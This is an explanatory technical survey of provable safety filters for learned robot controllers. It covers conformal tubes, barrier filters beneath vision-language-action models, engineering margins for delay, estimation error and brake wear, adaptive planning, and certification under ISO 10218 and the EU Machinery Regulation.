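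A world model can also predict a harmless future for a dangerous action. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes this failure in situations the training data don't cover. A common safeguard is to train several predictors and distrust them when they disagree, but they can all be wrong in the same way. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery zone to a simulated course. The car moved 1.5 times as fast there as in training, but the predictors' disagreement stayed low.

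Their own filter compares each predicted latent state with the one it computes from the next image. It draws a ball around the next prediction, with a radius based on recent errors, and uses the lowest V it can find inside the ball. The errors grew in the slippery zone, so the filter intervened earlier and the car avoided the obstacle.

Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the ball's radius, not on how often the car crashes. With an error target of 10 percent, a calibration allowance of 10 percent, an adaptation rate of 0.05 and 200 steps, the error can exceed the radius at up to 29.5 percent of steps under their formula, and the car could crash at any of them. The theorem also assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs, which may not be true if the floor is unexpectedly slippery. The program searches for the lowest V by gradient descent, so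 it may miss a lower value that a sound verifier would have accounted for.

### *Pixels to Proofs*, step by step

Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, go further and bound the chance that the latent state leaves a computed region at any point in a plan. Their method, SLS², works as follows:

1. Train an encoder that compresses a camera image to between 5 and 12 numbers in the constrained tasks. These numbers and their change since the previous image form the latent state s. A second network f predicts the next latent state from s and the action.
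2. Train a classifier on images labelled as safe or unsafe, with higher scores for safer images. Use conformal prediction to raise the passing score until at most a chosen fraction of unsafe images would pass.
3. Record the prediction errors e on separate data and fit a matrix Σ that describes their typical size and direction. Conformal prediction then gives a number q such that a new error satisfies eᵀΣ⁻¹e ≤ q with the required probability. The possible errors form an ellipsoid.
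4. Mark out the region that contains 90 percent of the recorded latent states, so that the planner can stay where it has data.
5. Plan a sequence of actions together with a feedback rule that corrects deviations. The ellipsoids from successive steps add up to a tube around the plan, and the whole tube must pass the classifier and stay in the region from step 4. The robot carries out the first action, takes a new image and plans again.

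The permitted failure probability δ is divided equally among the T steps of a plan, so each step is allowed δ/T. In a task with a grasped cube, a plan has 10 steps, so δ = 0.1 allows each step a 1 percent chance of failure, and q is the 48,907th smallest of 49,400 calibration scores. By the theorem, the latent state stays inside the tube for the whole plan with probability at least 1 − δ.

This requires prediction errors during operation to be exchangeable with those in the calibration data. But the calibration data came from the expert policies that supplied the training data, and the robot now follows a different planner. The classifier's guarantee has a similar weakness. It covers unsafe images drawn from the same distribution as the calibration images, but the planner searches for plans that the classifier accepts, so it may find the unsafe images that the classifier labels safe.

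Nonlinearity weakens the proof too. The tube comes from a linear approximation of f around the plan, but the calibrated ellipsoids measure only the error of f, not the error of the approximation. The planner also uses a linear approximation of the classifier, which is exact for the cube, whose classifier is affine, but not for the other two tasks, whose classifiers are small nonlinear networks.

Nath and colleagues tested the constrained planner in simulation on 35 random start-goal pairs per task. The table shows the share of runs that followed the rule.

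| Task and rule | SLS² | Same constraint, no tube | Latent reachability filter | No constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-joint arm: do not fold the second joint too far | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Grasped cube: keep the gripper below 9 cm | 94.3% | 30.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Rope held by two arms: clear a bump on the table | 100% | 69.4% | 37.1% | 54.3% |

SLS² reached the goal without breaking the rule in 100, 94.3 and 88.6 percent of runs respectively. The tube made a large difference in the two harder tasks. On the rope task, the latent reachability filter did worse than using no constraint, though Nath and colleagues trained this version of the filter themselves.

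All 35 runs were safe, which gives 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most 8.2 percent. The proved guarantee for the rope is much weaker. Its error level was 0.4, so even if that covers a whole plan, the guaranteed probability of safety is only 60 percent over 10 steps, or half a second at the recording rate. An average recorded episode lasts about 80 steps, or eight 10-step plans, and adding 40 percent for each gives a failure bound of 320 percent, which guarantees nothing. Nath and colleagues had enough calibration data to set a much smaller error level, but that would enlarge the ellipsoids, and the planner might find no safe plan.

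Each rope plan also took 0.65 seconds to compute, 13 times as long as a recorded time step. Unlike a simulator, a moving robot often can't wait that long. The tests on real arms used only the planner without constraints. All three rules also have formulas, which the simulator used to label the training images. For a rule without a formula, such as "don't spill", people would have to label the images.

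### A geometric filter beneath a vision-language-action model

A vision-language-action model is a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot motion. One widely used example, π0.5, can put a bowl on a cabinet, but it often knocks over other objects on the way. Retraining such a model is expensive and doesn't prove that it is safe, so several groups have left the model unchanged and placed a barrier filter between it and the arm.

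*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a safety layer called AEGIS. A vision-language model names the object in the scene that is most likely to be in the way. A detector finds that object in the image, a depth camera measures points on its surface, and a program encloses them in the smallest ellipsoid that fits. Another ellipsoid encloses the gripper, and a barrier condition keeps the two apart.

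Their theorem guarantees that the gripper never hits the obstacle, provided that the system has identified the right object and the ellipsoid contains all of it. Their program can violate the second condition because it removes stray readings by discarding the 20 percent of points farthest from the centre, which could include the handle of a mug.

Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deal with moving obstacles in *Your Model Already Knows*. They found that a single attention head in π0.5 usually shows which object the model is reaching for. Their filter, KNOWS, reads this signal at every step and treats every other object it has detected as an obstacle. If the signal is ambiguous, the filter treats the target as an obstacle too, and if no safe action exists, it stops the robot. However, if the filter mistakes an obstacle for the target, it stops protecting that object from collisions.

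Both of these filters guard only the gripper. Agarwal covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids, and tracks one moving hazard by following points on it from image to image. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects the whole arm and any object it holds. It replaces the obstacle ellipsoids with a map of occupied cells and computes a barrier function h by solving Poisson's equation, with h set to zero on every obstacle surface. In one dimension, between walls at 0 and L, a solution is h = x(L − x), which is zero at both walls and positive between them. The same method works for obstacles of any shape. The filter checks h only at certain points on the arm and held object, so it enlarges the obstacles by the spacing of those points to protect the surface between them.

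All four studies tested π0.5 in simulation on versions of the SafeLIBERO benchmark. Their rules for counting collisions differ, so the figures are comparable only within each row. The KNOWS figures are averages over its four groups of tasks with moving obstacles.

| Filter | Episodes with a collision, without → with filter | Task success, without → with filter |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIS (gripper, still obstacles) | 82.9% → 31.1% | 57.8% → 67.5% |
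| KNOWS (gripper, moving obstacles) | 76.3% → 26.9% | 69.4% → 69.1% |
| Five ellipsoids (still and moving obstacles) | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% |
| Occupancy map (whole arm, still obstacles) | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% |

The filter can raise task success by keeping the arm from toppling obstacles, which often block the target once they fall. It can also lower success by pushing the arm into positions absent from the model's training data. In one group of tasks, the occupancy-map filter lowered success from 49.5 to 39.0 percent, partly because the model kept directing the arm to pick up an object that the filter prevented it from touching. Wilkinson and colleagues also gave every method in their comparison the correct obstacle labels, so their results don't reflect errors in identifying the obstacle.

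Hu and colleagues attribute their remaining collisions mainly to perception, with some caused by unguarded parts of the arm. Agarwal's results suggest that there are other causes too. In one test with a moving hazard, giving the filter the hazard's exact shape and motion reduced collisions only from 22.4 to 18.4 percent. The filter assumes a particular joint motion for each hand motion, and the simulated arm may move differently. It also holds each command between updates. When its optimisation problem has no solution, it carries out the model's original action.

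Agarwal therefore treats the reduction in collisions as an experimental result. In tests on a small real arm, the arm touched the hazard in 11 of 16 episodes without the filter and 3 of 16 with it, while the number of completed tasks fell from 13 to 11. Wilkinson and colleagues demonstrated their filter on a real Franka arm with people reaching into the workspace, but did not report how many times it failed.

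### When the camera misses an object

With each of these filters, the corrected commands are guaranteed to keep the arm's guarded parts away from obstacles if the ellipsoids or the map contain every real obstacle and the arm moves as the model predicts. As with other safety filters, the proof doesn't need to cover the policy. But there is no proof that the networks identify and locate the obstacles correctly.

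If the perception system misses a glass altogether, the filter has no constraint for it and won't stop the arm from hitting it. A wider margin doesn't help, because there is no estimated position to put a margin around. The filter's records wouldn't show the mistake either. Hu and colleagues and Wilkinson and colleagues both plot barrier values that stay positive throughout a run, but these values measure only the distance to known obstacles.

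Guarding the wrong object has the same effect. In one of Agarwal's tests, the vision-language model gave the obstacle a plausible but incorrect name in 6 of 624 episodes, so the filter protected something else. AEGIS names only one obstacle, so a second glass on the table is unprotected even when every network works correctly.

An engineer can reduce this risk by treating all space as occupied until a sensor measures it as empty. An object hidden behind a box is then inside a forbidden region, though the robot may have to stop more often. This method still fails for a clear glass if the depth sensor measures through it and reports empty space.

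The engineer can also test the detector separately. The zero-failure bound requires about 3,000 independent encounters without a miss to show that the detector misses fewer than one object in a thousand. The objects and lighting in these tests need to be like those where the robot will work.

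## Carrying the proof over to the physical robot and to a regulator

Even if the perception system finds every obstacle, the proof applies to a model, and a physical robot brakes, reacts and measures a little differently. Suppose the wheeled robot drives towards the wall at 1.5 metres per second. In the model, it brakes at 2 metres per second squared and stops in 56 centimetres. The table shows how much extra room the robot needs when one assumption at a time is wrong.

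| What the model left out | Example | Usual repair | Extra room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance outside the bound | floor slopes down by 2° | raise the bound and redo the proof | 11.6 cm |
| Control step and delay | 20 ms step, 40 ms delay | brake earlier, or predict ahead | 9 cm |
| State-estimation error | 3 cm in position, 0.1 m/s in speed | assume the worst state that fits the measurement | 10.8 cm |
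| Wear | brakes 10% weaker | certify for worn brakes and inspect them | 6.3 cm |

These margins add up to 38 centimetres, but the robot needs 44 if all four errors occur together. This is because the stopping distance is v²/2b, so extra speed adds more distance when the brakes are weaker. An engineer who calculates each margin separately and adds them up will leave too little room.

### What the repairs cost

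The delay margin is the robot's speed multiplied by the delay. A hazard may appear just after the robot has read its sensors, so up to 20 milliseconds can pass before the next reading. The command then takes 40 milliseconds to reach the brakes. In those 60 milliseconds, the robot covers 1.5 × 0.06 = 0.09 metres at a steady speed. If the policy is accelerating the robot at 2 metres per second squared when the hazard appears, the robot starts to brake at 1.62 metres per second, and the margin doubles to almost 19 centimetres.

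An engineer can recover part of this by predicting where the robot will be when the command arrives. The state used in the proof must then include the commands still in transit. For a seven-joint arm with two commands in transit, this adds 14 variables to the existing 14.

A robot passing a corner can also break the rule between a program's checks. If the distance to the obstacle changes by at most L metres per second and the checks are τ seconds apart, the distance can fall up to Lτ/2 below the smaller of the two checked values. When L is 1.5 metres per second, that is 7.5 centimetres for checks every 0.1 seconds. Checking every 0.02 seconds reduces it to 1.5 centimetres but takes five times as much computation. Yun and colleagues need a similar bound and a high enough control rate to extend their theorem to the time between steps.

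Most of the margin for estimation error covers error in the speed estimate. An error of 0.1 metres per second requires 7.8 centimetres of margin at 1.5 metres per second and 15.3 centimetres at 3. To account for brake wear, the engineer can certify the robot as if its brakes were at the end of their life, but it will then keep more distance than it needs while they are new. The engineer can instead test the brakes regularly and replace them before they become weaker than the proof assumes.

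Rounding error usually amounts to less than a millimetre, but the proof has to account for it. In single precision, the common 32-bit number format, adding up n products in any order causes an error of at most about n × 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the sum of their absolute values. A verifier can include such errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, but this makes it slower. Converting the network to 8-bit numbers is a much larger change, so the engineer has to verify the converted network. For example, if an 8-bit output covers torques from −87 to 87 newton-metres, neighbouring values are about 0.7 newton-metres apart.

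Some rounding errors take days to appear. Suppose a controller stores the time in seconds in single precision and adds 0.02 at every step. Beyond 524,288 seconds, or about six days, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 0.0625 apart, so adding 0.02 changes nothing and the clock stops. A time-dependent policy then no longer behaves as its proof assumes. Counting steps as whole numbers avoids the problem.

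### Robust tubes

Calculating margins by hand becomes impractical for a long plan, because a push at one step still has an effect many steps later. A robust tube is a band around the planned path that contains every state the permitted disturbances could produce. Suppose feedback removes a fifth of the robot's position error at each step, and the disturbance adds at most 1 centimetre. The tube's half-width r then follows

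> next r = 0.8r + 1

With feedback, the half-width grows from 0 to 1, 1.8 and 2.44 centimetres and never exceeds 5, so the planner keeps the path 5 centimetres away from every obstacle. Without feedback, it would reach 50 centimetres after 50 steps. If the real disturbance can reach 1.5 centimetres, the limit rises to 7.5 centimetres, and the robot may hit an obstacle that the plan cleared by 5.

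For nonlinear dynamics, planners usually build the tube from a linear approximation and treat a bound on the approximation error as another disturbance. In *Planning to Learn*, Srinivasan, Panse and Chou (2026) tested planning without that bound. In a simulated steering task with disturbances at their limits, the vehicle was outside its tube in 2.2 percent of steps. In a second task, an earlier method that ignores the approximation error produced larger tubes, but the system still left them in 4.5 percent of steps. With the bound included, the vehicle never left its tube.

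### Updating the model while the robot works

Part of a disturbance is often a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the weight of a load. Suppose that in the tube example, 0.4 of the 1 centimetre is random and the rest comes from an unknown constant between −0.6 and 0.6. The random part can shift a measurement of the constant by at most 0.4, so the engineer knows before the robot moves that one measurement will narrow the range to ±0.4 or less. The tube's long-run half-width then falls from 5 centimetres to (0.4 + 0.4)/0.2 = 4. The constraint still holds during learning, because the range always contains the true value.

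Srinivasan and colleagues' planner, A-SLS, calculates this guaranteed learning for every candidate plan. It also accounts for a single gust both pushing the robot and distorting the estimate, instead of assuming the worst case for each independently. In the steering tests, this reduced the tube's volume to 18 percent of a non-adaptive planner's when the unknown quantity acted through the same channels as the controls, and to 53 percent when it did not. In a simulated quadrotor task, rewarding informative motion made the drone fly higher, where disturbances were weaker, and the typical volume of its position tube fell by about 97 percent.

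The planner then flew a real Crazyflie drone with an unknown ratio of thrust to acceleration, which depends on mass, battery level and motor health. The initial estimate was 10 percent too high, so the drone lost height at first, but it recovered as the estimate converged, which took about half a second. The drone reached the goal in all 15 runs. Planning took about 8 milliseconds of each 50-millisecond step.

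The proof assumes that the unknown quantity stays constant during a plan, and the program never widens its range for that quantity. As a battery drains, the true value could leave the range. Widening the range at each step by the largest possible drift would fix this but would also widen the tube.

Sometimes the whole function that describes the motion is uncertain. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, model it with a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction μ and a standard deviation σ for every state and action. They consider every function within √β · σ of the prediction, where

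> √β = B + √( information gained so far + 2 ln(n/δ) )

Here n is the number of state variables, δ is the permitted probability of error, and B is a known limit on the true function's complexity. With n = 6, δ = 1 percent, B = 2 and an information term of 10, the band extends 6.8 standard deviations on each side.

Every plan has to satisfy the constraints for all functions in the band and end in a set already known to be safe. For at least one of these functions, the plan also has to lead to an informative state. The robot learns from that state if it gets there and from the deviation if it doesn't. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true function stays in the band through all updates, so the robot stays safe throughout. This guarantee fails if B is too small, and recordings alone can't show that B is large enough. The robot also discovers only safe policies that it can reach through a continuous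 series of other safe ones.

### When the assumptions fail

It is hard to find reports of a physical robot violating a constraint that its designers claimed to guarantee. The nearest case is Agarwal's small real arm, which sometimes touched the hazard despite its barrier filter, though Agarwal claimed no guarantee. At least one of the filter's assumptions must have failed in those episodes.

In simulation, Srinivasan and colleagues deliberately violated an assumption of the proof by making the model error larger than the disturbance bound for a four-legged robot with 61 state variables and damaged joints. A-SLS succeeded in 38 of 40 runs, while the non-adaptive planner remained stable in only 24. The proof did not cover any of these runs, so the 38 successes are test results.

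Some methods update the range of an unknown quantity by keeping only the values that fit every measurement. If a disturbance exceeds its bound, these methods can exclude the true value. In the tube example, a measurement of 1.2 ± 0.4 doesn't overlap with the range ±0.6, so we can at least tell that an assumption is wrong. We couldn't tell this from the measurement if the two ranges overlapped but the overlap excluded the true value.

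### Certification under the ISO standards

Even with a proof of safety, a manufacturer selling a robot in the European Union has to assess the risks, compile a technical file and declare that the machine meets the legal requirements. Some machines also have to be assessed by an independent body. The people doing these assessments have to decide whether the disturbance bound in the proof is believable and whether the formula expresses the right rule.

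The voluntary standard ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, and new editions of both its parts came out in February 2025. *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) covers the robot itself, and *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the application and the robot cell. The evidence for Part 1 includes a risk assessment, reliable safety functions with fault detection, and verification and validation. The safety functions include limits on stopping time and distance. None of the headings in the main text mentions machine learning or mathematical proof.

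Reliability here means how rarely a safety function fails dangerously. Performance level d, a common target for robots, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers calculate this rate mainly from the failure rates of parts such as relays and encoders. They can infer little from it about how often a network that runs exactly as trained will output the wrong action. Demonstrating the same rate with 95 percent confidence would take three million hours of trials, or 342 years, without a dangerous failure.

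The limits on contact between robots and people used to be in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, its content is now in Part 2, which distinguishes between a body part that is clamped and one that is pushed but can move away. The limits go back to studies of pain onset at the University of Mainz, and the evidence is mainly measurements of force and pressure.

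A proof about contact would need a model of the human body. If a body part acts like a spring of stiffness k, and a robot part with effective mass m hits it at speed v, the peak force is v√(mk). With a mass of 4 kilograms, a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and an illustrative force limit of 200 newtons, the robot may move at up to 0.63 metres per second. An arm's effective mass changes with its pose, so a constant force limit becomes a nonlinear constraint on joint angles and speeds.

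### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) will replace the Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC, on 20 January 2027. Unlike the ISO standards, it is binding. It requires a risk assessment that covers foreseeable changes in a machine's behaviour over its life, and it requires that errors in the control logic not lead to hazardous situations. The instructions must specify safety inspections and, where appropriate, criteria for replacing worn parts. The braking force assumed in a proof could serve as one such criterion.

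A machine with "self-evolving behaviour" that operates with some autonomy must never act beyond its defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct it at any time. It must also record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must be able to produce that data for a year. Staying inside a movement space is a state constraint, so a manufacturer could prove it with an invariant set. However, the rules for control systems don't mention mathematical proof. The European Union explains in the recitals that following standards is voluntary and that other technical solutions are acceptable if the manufacturer demonstrates compliance in the technical file. A manufacturer can therefore submit a proof as evidence but doesn't have to.

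A European Parliament summary confirms that independent assessment is compulsory for six categories of product. Two of them cover safety components and embedded systems with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. The recitals justify this on the grounds that such systems are opaque and depend on data, and they exempt software that cannot learn or evolve.

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a network whose weights stay fixed after training. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, points out that most AI systems in machinery learn only before deployment. Its *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* suggests that a pre-trained model may count if its behaviour adapts during operation, but this interpretation is not law.

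The category depends on what performs the safety function, so the robot's design can affect how the law treats it. If a hand-written filter protects people from a learned policy, the filter performs the safety function, and the compulsory assessment for self-evolving systems probably doesn't apply. If the filter uses a learned value function, whether the assessment applies depends on the missing definition. A filter that updates its model during operation is the clearest case for independent assessment. The Regulation also forbids a machine from changing its own settings in ways that could lead to hazardous situations. A proof that the constraint holds throughout learning would be direct evidence on this point.

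Retraining can also require a new assessment. If the manufacturer did not foresee the retraining, and it increases a risk enough to require new protective measures, whoever retrains the policy has to reassess the affected parts.

The European Union changed the rules for AI in machinery in July 2026. The Commission must now add requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028 that correspond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which will not apply directly. Until standards for AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can use those adopted under the AI Act. In August 2026, EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reported that the Machinery Regulation still had no standards for AI. For ordinary robot cells, the Slovak Office of Standards, Metrology and Testing's *STN EN ISO 10218-2* (2025), a national edition of ISO 10218-2, includes an annex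 that links the standard to the old Machinery Directive.

Walking robots fit poorly into these rules. The Regulation requires a machine to cut power to its motors after a normal stop, but a humanoid without power falls over, and machines must also be stable enough not to fall. The Regulation does allow a stop with the power on if the machine monitors and maintains the stopped condition. The balance controller then arguably performs a safety function, and many balance controllers are learned. A separate ISO project, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. Until a standard is published, manufacturers have to justify their own solution in the technical file.

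### A checklist for a published guarantee

The right-hand column applies the questions to the quadrotor that Yun and colleagues trained with PS2-RL.

| Item | What to ask | Quadrotor with PS2-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Does the formula express the intended rule, including between steps? | height below 3 metres, actions within their limits |
| Start set | Will the robot always start there? | states from which the learned recovery policy works |
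| Horizon | One step, a fixed time or unlimited? | unlimited |
| Model | Who measured how far it is from the machine? | assumed exact, with each action held until the next step |
| Disturbance bound | What is the number, and what supports it? | zero |
| What was verified, and by what tool | The policy, a filter or a certificate? Does the tool account for rounding? | a written theorem covers the filter, and a small set near hover has its own certificate; no verifier checked the networks |
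| What was only sampled | Which figures come from trials? | 10,000 safe simulated flights; the backup run, checked at finitely many moments |

If a paper gives no disturbance bound, it is safest to assume the bound is zero. The proof then includes no margin for slopes, delay, measurement error or wear, so whoever puts the policy on a real robot has to add these margins and check that the robot can still do its job.
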